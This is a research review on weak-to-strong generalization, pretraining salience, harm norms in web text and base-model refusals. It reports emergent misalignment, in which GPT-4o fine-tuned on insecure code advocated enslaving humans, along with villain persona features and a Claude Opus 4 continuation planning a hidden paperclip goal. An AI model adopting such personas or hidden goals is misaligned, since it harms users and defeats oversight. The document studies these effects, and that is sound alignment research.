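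Fine-tuning on weak labels can make a concept easier to read from a model's activations. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy from the base model's final activations, while full fine-tuning on correct labels reached 82%. When the model was first fine-tuned on weak labels, a probe trained on correct labels reached 78%, noticeably better than the weakly trained model's own answers. The faulty labels had made the right answer easier to recover, even in cases where the model still gave the wrong one. The Bayesian model can't represent this effect because its labels change only the choice between concepts and leave the concepts themselves unchanged.

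Very few labels can be enough to select a concept that is already salient to the model. On many of seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. With weak labels in the prompt instead, the largest students matched or beat students fine-tuned on weak labels in the ordinary way. Five weak labels can hardly teach a model to do a task, so they must mainly have helped it identify which task to do.

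An image experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that models can sometimes learn concepts without implicit labels. The students were probes on DINO, a family of image models trained without labels, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. The probe on the larger DINO model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, giving a PGR of about 42%. DINO must have learned to distinguish the categories from regularities in the images alone. A language model could similarly learn some concepts from what texts have in common, without star ratings or corrections, though this is easier to imagine for topic than for harmlessness.

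### Theories of what pretraining contributes

Several groups have tried to prove when a student can learn more than its supervisor knows. Most assume that pretraining has already given the student some knowledge of the right concept. Their theorems therefore cover how a concept's salience affects what weak labels elicit, but not how pretraining text makes a concept salient.

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) uses a model close to the Bayesian one. It treats a strong model as a mixture of concepts, where concept $k$ has a prior weight $\alpha_k$. The supervisor labels examples according to the right concept, $k^*$, but does so badly. If its mistakes are systematic, fine-tuning on its labels leaves an error that no number of labels can remove. The student ends up between its original behavior and the supervisor's, both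 of which are wrong.

They propose a different procedure. Someone puts a few weakly labeled examples in the strong model's prompt, has the model answer the remaining questions again, and then fine-tunes it on the new answers. Up to a constant factor, the error is then at most

$$\frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n_{\text{new}}} + \sum_{k \neq k^*} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k^*}}\, e^{-\rho\, n}$$

The first term is the usual error from a limited number of new answers, $n_{\text{new}}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. The second term starts with the prior odds of each wrong concept and shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, $n$. It shrinks faster with a better supervisor, which has a larger $\rho$.

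In this theory, more labels always favor the right concept, unlike in the example with the 85% rival. This is because the theory assumes that the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble any other concept in the strong model. That assumption rules out imitation, so the theorem is not evidence against the worry that models will predict their supervisors' judgments.

The competing concepts can also be whole characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe post-training as eliciting and refining one of the many characters a model learned to simulate in pretraining. Somerstep and colleagues tested something similar by having small models answer questions in the voice of a pirate. One model wrongly said that John Wayne, rather than Paul Newman, played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. A student model trained on such answers could learn to play either a pirate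 who knows about films or a pirate who gets facts about them wrong.

Direct fine-tuning taught GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini the pirate's voice but made their answers much less accurate. When the models first answered the questions again, they learned most of the voice and stayed about as accurate as before. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini scored 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for style with this procedure, compared with 3.8 and 8.4 when the training passed through an intermediate model instead. Both models had already been through post-training, so these experiments provide weaker evidence about base models.

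Somerstep and colleagues also tried math problems, where fine-tuning on weak solutions often made GPT-3.5-Turbo less accurate. They argue that a student should have to beat both its supervisor and the same model before fine-tuning. This test is stricter than requiring a positive PGR, but its result depends on how well the researchers prompt the original model.

Yao and colleagues instead model pretraining as a starting point for gradient descent. Their inputs are random vectors that vary most along one direction, which represents the dominant concept in the pretraining data. The student's pretraining is PCA, which finds this direction. The correct labels depend on a target direction, and the supervisor has only an approximation of it. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier proof to show that if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, a student with random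 starting weights learns almost nothing about a hard enough concept, even from correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the target moves closer, then stalls at a distance that depends partly on the supervisor's bias.

In the simulations, a student whose starting direction had a correlation of 0.1 with the target never beat its supervisor. Students that started at 0.7 or above soon beat it, but slowly got worse if training went on too long. Salience has a more lasting effect in this theory than in the Bayesian model, where enough labels outweigh any prior, because a student that starts too far from the right concept may never learn it.

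With models of about 1 billion parameters as supervisors, the pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B showed a similar pattern of failure, improvement and leveling off. For Pythia, weak supervision failed at roughly the first 15 of 154 checkpoints, which cover only about 3% of training because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often at the start. Weak labels could therefore elicit harmlessness comparisons early in training. Training continued on many more passages about harm, but the model's accuracy stopped rising. Either more text no longer made the concept more salient, or the supervisor's mistakes had begun to limit accuracy, as the theory predicts.

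Yao and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a linear probe predicted how well weak supervision would work. Over the first 50 checkpoints, probe accuracy explained 90% of the variation in the student's accuracy for Pythia on harmlessness and 66% on helpfulness. For OLMo the figures were 56% and 44%. The model's loss on held-out text was a worse predictor in three of the four cases and about equally good in the fourth. But the paper describes the student as a linear layer on a frozen model, which is nearly a probe itself, so the two accuracies would be somewhat correlated anyway. Both also rise early in training, as most measures of a model's ability do.

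Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has narrowed each task down to a small set of directions but hasn't found the exact one. They prove that a two-layer network can then find it from weak labels. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the number of dimensions left to search, and hardly depends on the total number of dimensions. If pretraining narrows the search to 128 dimensions instead of 512, the student needs about an eighth as many examples. This is one way to make precise the idea that weak labels only have to select a concept.

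The test used artificial data with 1,024 dimensions, 128 of them relevant to the task. Within 10,000 steps of weak supervision, the neurons that had started out suitably aligned pointed almost exactly in the target direction, while neurons for a related second task kept their original directions. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels hadn't finished learning the first task after 20 million steps, and by then it had overwritten much of the second. The comparison is uneven because ordinary fine-tuning used inputs from all 1,024 dimensions, while weak supervision used inputs mostly from the relevant ones.

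Awano and Suzuki suggest that the extra next-token training on dialogues helped reward modeling in the same way, by focusing the student on relevant inputs. They warn that this training could also overwrite related concepts. Their theory doesn't explain how a student corrects its supervisor. The error it guarantees on the target task is never lower than the supervisor's, and the student does better overall only because it keeps other abilities that the supervisor lacks.

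Not every theory requires pretraining for a student to outperform its weak supervisor. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that a student with random starting weights can do so when it can represent nonlinear patterns that its linear supervisor can't. Yao and colleagues accept such results and limit their claim to large language models. Their most direct evidence is the failures at the earliest checkpoints.

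## Norms against harm in ordinary human writing

People wrote about harm, and condemned it, for thousands of years before anyone built an AI assistant. If a base model can learn a usable concept of harmlessness from that writing, weak labels might elicit harmlessness about as easily as sentiment. It would then matter little that assistant-style harmlessness is rare in pretraining text, which is the fourth premise of the hypothesis.

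### Four senses of harmlessness

The word can refer to at least four things, and they differ enormously in prevalence:

- harm as a topic, as when a newspaper reports a poisoning
- disapproval of harm, as when readers of an advice column condemn a man who put out poison for his neighbor's cat
- declining as a speech act, as when a pharmacist won't fill a forged prescription
- an assistant's policy on which requests to decline, as when a chatbot explains which cleaning products are dangerous to mix but won't help a user gas someone

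Harm is one of the most common topics in news, history, medicine and crime fiction. Such text helps a model recognize danger, but it doesn't necessarily contain any objection to harm. A toxicology textbook, for example, describes lethal doses in the same tone as the rest of its material.

Disapproval of harm is also abundant, and it often comes with implicit labels. Criminal codes attach penalties to acts, and court reports show those penalties applied in particular cases. Professional codes list what doctors and engineers must not do, while etiquette guides and forum rules cover smaller offenses. Novels show who is cruel through other characters' reactions. *Conversation Analysis and genre theory* counts reproaches, complaints, proverbs and outrage among the everyday forms in which people negotiate right and wrong.

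People also regularly decline requests. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* examined video recordings of people in eight cultures asking each other for small favors, such as passing a utensil. Most requests succeeded, and people who declined normally gave a reason, so a polite refusal with an explanation is a familiar pattern. But passing a utensil harms nobody, so refusals of this kind teach a model to decline politely with a reason, but not to decline because a request is harmful. Refusals on moral grounds appear mostly in writing about professionals and in fiction, where an engineer might refuse to approve an unsafe bridge.

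An assistant's policy is the only one of the four that is clearly rare in older text. Professional codes come closest, but a pharmacist can check the prescription and see the customer, while an assistant usually has only the words of the request. It may also give the same answer to thousands of people with different intentions. There is little older writing about which requests someone in that position should refuse.

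### How often people object to harm

Moderators' decisions give a rough idea of what people object to online. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) used more than 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 Reddit communities. For each community, a classifier predicted which comments its moderators would remove. Among comments that at least 85 of the 100 classifiers would have removed, the study found eight kinds of violation, including racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks and abuse of moderators.

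Communities with very different subjects therefore share many norms, which supports the abundance argument. But none of the eight norms concerns helping someone do something dangerous. According to the study, communities may treat hateful comments as violations because they disrupt discussion, not necessarily because everyone finds them abhorrent. A model that learned harmlessness from these decisions would learn to be civil but might still explain how to make a bomb.

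Moderation is also an incomplete label. After a moderator removes a comment, a web crawler usually finds only the notice and the surviving replies. The rules vary between communities too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) counted violations of the eight shared norms in 97 Reddit communities and left out comments that broke only a community's own rules. It describes a tension between local and shared norms, so the same comment can carry opposite labels in two communities.

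Moral talk is less common than most people think. In *The paucity of morality in everyday talk* (Atari, Mehl and colleagues, 2023), people estimated on average that 21.5% of their daily conversation touches on morality. Trained annotators then read 50,961 transcribed snippets of everyday conversation, recorded at random moments by an app on participants' phones. They found moral content in only 4.7%, even though their definition was broad enough to include "I love you" as an expression of care. The share was 2.2% in a computational analysis of 111,886 Facebook posts.

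These figures suggest that much of what people write does not involve norms, but moral content is still far more common than assistant refusals. If a moral judgment helps to predict one word in 100 in the 2.2% of posts with moral content, that would be about one word in 4,500 across all posts. This is roughly 2,000 times as frequent as the one token in 10 million assumed earlier for the wording of refusals. Legal documents and novels probably contain more moral content than Facebook posts.

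### Right and wrong in pretrained models

Frequent disapproval of harm in pretraining text only helps if models learn a usable concept from it. Early evidence that they do comes from BERT, which Google released years before ChatGPT. *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021) reports a "moral direction" in BERT's activations that reflects what people consider right and wrong to do. The paper proposes using such directions to reduce toxic output.

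Since BERT had no training as an assistant, the direction must come from ordinary text. But it could partly be a sentiment direction. Words for wrong acts, such as "murder" and "steal", are mostly unpleasant too, so a test on short phrases may not separate wrongness from unpleasantness. A stricter test would use acts that sound pleasant but are wrong, such as flattering an elderly relative to get her savings.

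A later experiment bears more directly on how little supervision is enough. In a training method called Constitutional AI, an AI model replaces human raters and rates answers using a list of written principles. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, replaced the list with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest dialogue models still became harmless assistants and stated no interest in goals like gaining power, even though the principle doesn't mention such goals.

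One sentence can't teach a model what is good for humanity, so its effect must depend on what the model already represents. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of the method, makes this point and warns that the model fills in the sentence's meaning from its training data, which may favor the perspectives best represented there. It adds that developers may not notice this before they release the model. Kundu and colleagues used dialogue models rather than base models, so some of the meaning may have come from earlier training on conversations.

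More detailed principles still gave finer control over specific kinds of harm. We would expect this if models learn to disapprove of harm from ordinary text, but that text doesn't determine most of an assistant's policy. A short instruction is enough to bring out the disapproval, but someone has to write down the exact limits.

### Votes and reverted edits

Web pages also contain explicit judgments that can serve as preference labels. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested whether training on such judgments helps a model learn human preferences from little data. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. It used millions of pairs of texts, with one labeled better based on votes on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, comments on Reddit, and Wikipedia edits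 that editors had reverted as suspected vandalism.

The model gives each text a score $r$ and receives the penalty

$$L = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

The penalty is about 0.13 if it scores the better text two points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores the worse text two points higher.

The extra stage clearly improved accuracy in models with more than about 1 billion parameters when the later fine-tuning used only 500 pairs. The improvement was smaller with 5,000 pairs. These results are averages over seven datasets: human rankings of summaries, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a text, and the five parts of ETHICS, the benchmark of everyday moral judgments. So votes and reverted edits helped with moral judgment among other things, but none of the seven datasets tests whether a model can pick the less harmful of two chat answers.

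Askell and colleagues replaced each ranking with simple judgments that one text was good and the other bad, which raised accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points at 500 pairs. They suspect that a model trained on exact rankings has to unlearn them when a new task ranks things differently. Forum votes may therefore carry over best as a rough distinction between good and bad contributions.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) does not show whether training on votes and edits helps harmlessness as much as helpfulness, because every preference model in the paper went through that extra stage. Training some models without it would have allowed a test, since the team had collected about 118,000 comparisons in which people chose the more helpful answer and 44,000 in which people tried to provoke the model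 and chose the more harmful one.

Their results show that large models can learn helpfulness and harmlessness together more easily than small ones. When the team gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. Accuracy also improved more predictably with size and data when they trained on helpfulness alone, probably because the conversations in which people tried to provoke the model were very different from the helpfulness ones.

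A much larger study suggests that votes mainly reflect answer quality. For *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues at the AI developer Qwen trained models on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers. As data and model size grew, the models got better at spotting planted flaws, and the larger ones got better at recognizing correct answers. Performance on subjective preferences showed no such trend, which the team links to raters' tastes in style, such as a preference for longer answers.

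In a smaller comparison, a model trained only on votes from Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 75.0 on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on votes from all of Stack Exchange gave 76.7, and Reddit votes gave 59.5. If votes taught models mainly about conduct, we would expect Reddit to do better, because it is full of arguments about conduct, while mathematics answers contain almost no norms against harm. But the RMB score is an average, so it could hide a difference between helpfulness and harmlessness.

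### Narrow training that changes a model's whole character

More surprising evidence comes from a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including some that advocated enslaving humans. They named the effect emergent misalignment, and other researchers have produced it by training models on subtly harmful medical, legal and financial advice.

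The training data fit at least two rules equally well, a narrow one such as "write insecure code" and a broad one such as "act like someone who means harm". So when the model follows the broad rule on new questions, that preference must come from the model rather than the data. The tests whose examples fit both sentiment and subject rely on the same logic, and by that standard bad character is a salient concept.

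Marks and colleagues explain the effect as an inference about character, in which training on an answer makes the assistant more like whoever would have given it. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's code is more likely than average to be malicious. The best support for this explanation is that the effect goes away when the prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. The model trains on the same code, but writing it on request is no longer a sign of bad character.

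In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into separate features. They found several features for misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" feature that controlled emergent misalignment most strongly. Marks and colleagues point out that this feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Emergent misalignment also occurred in models without safety training, so the concept of a bad character can't depend on that training. A few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behavior.

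### Tracing bad character to web text

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, asked which kinds of web page these features correspond to. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. On eight unrelated open-ended questions, these models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while models fine-tuned on good advice in the same fields almost never did. Most answers from the models trained on harmful advice were still not misaligned, so the broad rule is salient but does not fully displace the narrow one.

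The harmful training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened those for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity. To test whether such features cause misaligned behavior, the team added them to the activations of well-behaved models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, higher than any of the harmful fine-tuning had. Only about a fifth of the selected features had an effect like this, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

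The same intervention could also reduce misalignment. In a Llama model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. In one of the Gemma models, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty had a similar effect. Both features seem to belong to a character who wouldn't cause harm, though neither represents an explicit rule against it.

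Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the harmful features. They found fan-site pages about villains, stories of domination and coercion, first-person accounts of abuse, and many sarcastic opinion posts. The developers have not published the four models' training data, so the team used an open corpus. The search shows what kind of text activates the features, but it can't establish that this text created them.

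The team then turned the retrieved documents into answers, wrote matching questions, and fine-tuned models on 1,000 of these pairs. The models became incoherent more often than they became misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and in that run almost a third of all answers were incoherent. But when a language model used the same documents only as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate of misaligned answers rose to about 10%, with few incoherent answers. Random documents used in the same way produced a rate of only 4% in the same model and settings, so the content mattered as well as the format.

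Ordinary writing about villains may therefore give a model a villainous persona without making the assistant adopt it. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning connects an existing persona to the assistant role, although they can't rule out that some property of machine-written text is responsible. If good character works the same way, millions of pages that condemn cruelty could give a model a clear concept of a decent person, but it would still need examples in the right format to make the assistant a decent person.

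Two other studies support a role for pretraining. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that models' activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how aligned their answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on associations the models already had. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the pretraining data directly, using artificial tasks that each had an "aligned" and a "misaligned" version.

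All the models in that experiment first learned the aligned versions in fine-tuning and then the misaligned version of one task, to test how far the misalignment would spread to other domains. For an easy task, the share of misaligned pretraining data made almost no difference, and misalignment spread to 15% to 18% of cases. For a hard task, the ratio of this spread to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share of misaligned data rose from 32.5% to 100%. Prevalence may therefore matter mostly for concepts that are hard to learn. But the lowest share was nearly a third of the data, so the experiment doesn't cover anything as rare as assistant refusals.

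### An assistant modeled on helpful people

Good character seems to generalize too. In 2021, before developers had standard methods for training assistants, Askell and colleagues turned base models into rough assistants by putting 14 invented conversations at the start of the prompt. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the models often avoided harmful behavior. Their pretraining text, mostly web pages and books, predated ChatGPT and so contained none of its transcripts. The most likely explanation is that polite, honest and helpful characters in ordinary writing also tend not to help people hurt each other.

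Research on how models represent the assistant internally also supports this view. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona of several open models to a single direction in their activations, which Anthropic describes as closely associated with helpful, professional human archetypes. Marks and colleagues say this direction already exists in the base versions of these models, where it appears to represent people who resemble an assistant. That fits their account of post-training as selecting among characters the model has already learned.

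This lets older text influence an assistant's policy. A model that represents the assistant as something like a conscientious professional can draw on what it has read about when such people refuse. But the connection isn't very stable. Some prompts and some ordinary conversations, especially emotional ones, push a model away from the assistant end of the axis.

The assistant is also an AI, and writing about AI gives it different characters to imitate, such as HAL 9000 and the Terminator, which Marks and colleagues mention. When they started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. They think post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded such a goal. Some traits that developers want, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working alongside many copies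 of oneself, have few precedents in any fiction. For these traits, the premise about rarity holds regardless of what people have written about harm.

### Whether values are easy to learn

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make the broadest version of the abundance argument in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. They argue that a society's basic values can't be very complicated, because almost everyone understands them and children pick them up within a few years. They add that these values appear throughout the text that models learn from. They conclude that models will learn the values early and that instilling them will be easy. Beren Millidge similarly argues that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, so a model's grasp of human values should extend to new situations at least as well as its other abilities.

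Text shows people breaking norms as well as keeping them, and this contrast makes the norms easier to learn. Sentiment would not be salient if every review were positive, and a corpus without cruelty would give a model little reason to distinguish cruelty from kindness. But pretraining rewards a model for predicting a villain's next line just as much as a hero's. The features that Vetter and colleagues studied are a direct result of this, since a model can't write a convincing manipulator without representing manipulation.

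Norms also conflict. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* describes daily life as full of situations where values compete and obligations to different people clash. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as harmful depends on the culture and on who is asking. Bai and colleagues found that people judging only helpfulness preferred models trained only to be helpful over models trained to be both helpful and harmless. They attribute this partly to their data, which taught models to avoid harmful requests but rarely showed them how to respond constructively.

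The most serious objection is that a model can know a norm without following it. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that human feedback produces systems whose answers people rate highly, and that a capable system could give such answers without being a system people would want. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, adds that most of Pope and Belrose's case depends on developers continuing to train AI in roughly the current way.

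This objection matters much more for whether advanced AI will be safe than for what weak labels can elicit, because a student that recognizes cruelty without caring about it can still label it correctly. Conflicts between norms are a bigger problem for elicitation. Suppose a user asks what dose of a common painkiller is lethal. Ordinary writing often says that people should be honest, respect others' choices and protect the vulnerable. It rarely shows which of these should come first when the person answering can't tell whether the question comes from a nurse, a novelist or a person in crisis. The student would have to learn that ranking from the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.

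## Assistant transcripts and refusals in web text since 2022

Older writing doesn't specify most of an assistant's policy. But since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some text written by assistants has ended up on the web pages that developers collect for pretraining. If enough of it shows assistants declining dangerous requests, newer base models could learn the policy directly, and the premise that assistant norms are rare and recent would hold only for older models.

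### Signs of ChatGPT in Common Crawl

Much of the web text in pretraining corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves a snapshot of the public web about once a month. The AI company Hugging Face combined 96 of these snapshots into FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). When Hugging Face trained small models on each snapshot separately, several of the most recent snapshots gave strong results, and the team wondered whether text from ChatGPT was the reason.

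Researchers knew of no foolproof way to detect text written by ChatGPT, so they counted seven words and phrases that it often uses: "as a large language model", "certainly!", "it's important to note", "delve", "dive into", "rich tapestry" and "intertwined". The frequency of these stayed roughly constant until a web snapshot from spring 2023, then rose steeply.

This shows that assistant-written text was entering the corpus, but not how much, because people also write "delve" and much of ChatGPT's writing contains none of the seven phrases. Of the seven, only "as a large language model" is typical of refusals, and Hugging Face did not report that phrase separately.

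### How much of the web AI now writes

Later studies used detectors, which are classifiers trained to recognize AI-written text. Pew Research Center ran one on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026). The detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Pew attributes those flags mostly to errors, because a commercial version of the detector flagged very few. By July 2026, the flagged share was 10%.

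A snapshot mixes old and new pages, so the share of AI writing is higher among new pages than in the snapshot as a whole. In the July 2026 snapshot, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI writing. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and they may not be typical. But Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) found a similar share in a different archive in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*. According to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*, they estimated about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025.

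In the newest estimate, 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, a much higher figure than Pew's. It comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages and corrected for detector false alarms and misses.

| Study | Pages covered | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
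| Pew Research Center | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Dated pages published since ChatGPT, July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language websites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 32.8% |

The two Common Crawl studies' estimates for English pages differ by a factor of three, although both used the same open detector. Part of the difference probably comes from the correction for missed pages. Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed about 42% of what Common Crawl had saved.

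Both studies found far less AI text on university and government sites than on .com sites. Pew flagged about 1% of .edu and .gov pages in 2026, compared with about 10% of .com pages. Visokay and colleagues estimate about 6% and 29.5% for the same two groups. They also found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least connected websites and 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones.

The share of AI-written text in a pretraining corpus can differ a lot from its share in the latest crawl. FineWeb includes snapshots from as far back as 2013, which dilute the recent ones. Its educational subset leaves out 92% of the text, and a filter like that could remove a larger or smaller proportion of AI writing than of human writing. A corpus that favors universities and other well-connected sites would probably contain less AI writing.

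### From AI-written articles to refusals

Most AI-written pages contain no refusals. A model could learn from these pages how assistants sound, but not which requests they decline. An article on choosing kitchen tiles, for example, may have an assistant's vocabulary and tone. The Decoder reports that Dolezal and colleagues found that AI text is making the web more positive.

Refusals reach web pages when someone publishes a chatbot's reply without reading it, as in a product description that contains an apology, but the request that prompted the refusal is usually missing. These fragments should have little effect if salience depends on how often text pairs a dangerous request with a refusal, as the failed experiment on poems about the sun suggests.

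None of these studies counted refusals. Researchers could count particular phrases with infini-gram, a search engine that Liu developed and used to index four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens. The counts would have the usual problems of a phrase search.

A rough calculation suggests that web text would contain many refusals even if only a tiny share of AI-written pages included one. An average Common Crawl snapshot has about 1.6 billion pages with enough text to analyze. If 24% of them contain AI writing, about 380 million pages do. If one in 10,000 of those includes a refusal, a rate chosen only for illustration, one snapshot would contain about 38,000 refusals, though many would reappear in the next snapshot. By comparison, OLMo-7B formed linear representations of factual relations at about 1,000 co-occurrences per pair.

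Chat logs are a better source because they contain the request as well as the refusal. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) studies how users react to refusals in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Its main analysis includes ten assistants with at least 500 refusals each, so the collections contain at least 5,000 refusals. Access to LMSYS-Chat-1M and the full version of WildChat is restricted, so web crawlers are unlikely to pick up these copies, but a developer could add them to a corpus.

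### Base models that refuse

Some base models refuse harmful requests. In a 2024 experiment, researchers gave 100 such requests to three base models and their chat versions, and counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90%. Earlier that year, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* had expressed the usual view at the time, that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

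Two of the base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, were trained after ChatGPT's release, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT, yet it also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, often a statement that it didn't understand or didn't know how to help, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. In a follow-up test, Pythia 12B, whose corpus dates from 2020, refused 13%.

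The percentage might overstate LLaMA 1's refusals, since this method counts "I cannot understand the question" as a refusal, and the model sometimes just repeated the request. Small prompt changes can also change a base model's behavior considerably, so differences between these rates don't reliably show which model has the stronger tendency to refuse.

Base models also refuse outside laboratory tests. The conversations Kireyev analyzed include some with the base version of LLaMA 13B. A language model labeled at least 500 of LLaMA's first replies to risky messages as refusals, although this label too covers replies in which the model claims it can't help. Users were about as likely to write again after one of these refusals as after an answer. For about half of the models Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal lowered the likelihood that users would write again by 3 to 17 percentage points.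 Kireyev suggests that safety training may make refusals off-putting.

A newer base model refused less often. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests, compared with 98% to 99% for two post-trained versions. It refused only 1% of harmless requests, so it did distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Whether post-training reuses the base model's refusals

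If base models already have a way to refuse, post-training might only need to strengthen it. Researchers test this with a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that base models' activations already align with their chat versions' refusal direction on harmful requests, and much less on harmless ones.

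That could mean only that base models recognize harm, so the 2024 experiment tested whether the direction also affects their behavior. When the researchers added it to the base models' activations, the models refused more than 88% of the harmful requests and began refusing harmless ones too. In Qwen and Gemma, directions from the base and chat versions had similar effects. The researchers concluded that chat training had reinforced a mechanism those two models had learned in pretraining.

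Directions carried over less well between the base and chat versions of LLaMA 1 than between those of newer models, and the base model's own direction often produced claims of incapacity. This would make sense if newer models had learned from leaked transcripts what a chatbot's refusal looks like. But LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, so the experiment can't show that the missing transcripts caused the difference.

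*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* casts doubt on whether base and post-trained models share a refusal direction, even in newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's refusal direction had very little similarity to those of the post-trained versions. The final assistant refused only 8% of harmless requests when the base direction was added to its activations, but all of them when its own direction was added. An intermediate version, fine-tuned on example answers, refused 85% with the base direction. Tests on Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 also indicated that the base direction carries over poorly.

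These results conflict less with the 2024 experiment than they seem to, because a chat model's direction can trigger refusals in the base model even if the base model's direction does little in the chat model. Post-training may build on an early tendency to refuse and change it so much that the base model's direction no longer controls it.

The same study found that post-training changed truth directions much less, leaving them very similar to those in the base model. When tested on the post-trained models, a truth probe trained on the base model's activations differed in accuracy by less than 4 percentage points from probes trained on those models' own activations. The hypothesis predicts this contrast, but developers also train much harder on refusals than on judging simple factual statements, so refusal might have changed more even if both concepts had been equally salient in the base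 model.

### Why a base model would refuse

Leaked assistant transcripts are the simplest explanation for the newer models' refusals, and the chatbot-like wording of Qwen's and Gemma's refusals supports it. But transcripts can't explain why LLaMA 1 and Pythia refuse. If transcripts were the main cause, Llama 3.1, released in 2024, should also refuse more often than LLaMA 1. It refused less than half as often, though the two studies used different requests.

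Developers' filtering of pretraining text could also have contributed. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe content. If a filter removes passages in which someone complies with a dangerous request, refusals become a larger share of the remaining responses to such requests.

Instruction data, meaning example requests paired with good answers, would have a more direct effect than assistant transcripts in web text. The Qwen team mixed such data into the pretraining of Qwen2, as it had for earlier Qwen models, and also used Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. The base version of Qwen 1.5 handled the chat version's prompt format easily, which suggests that its training data included something similar. Qwen's base models are therefore poor evidence of what models learn from ordinary web pages.

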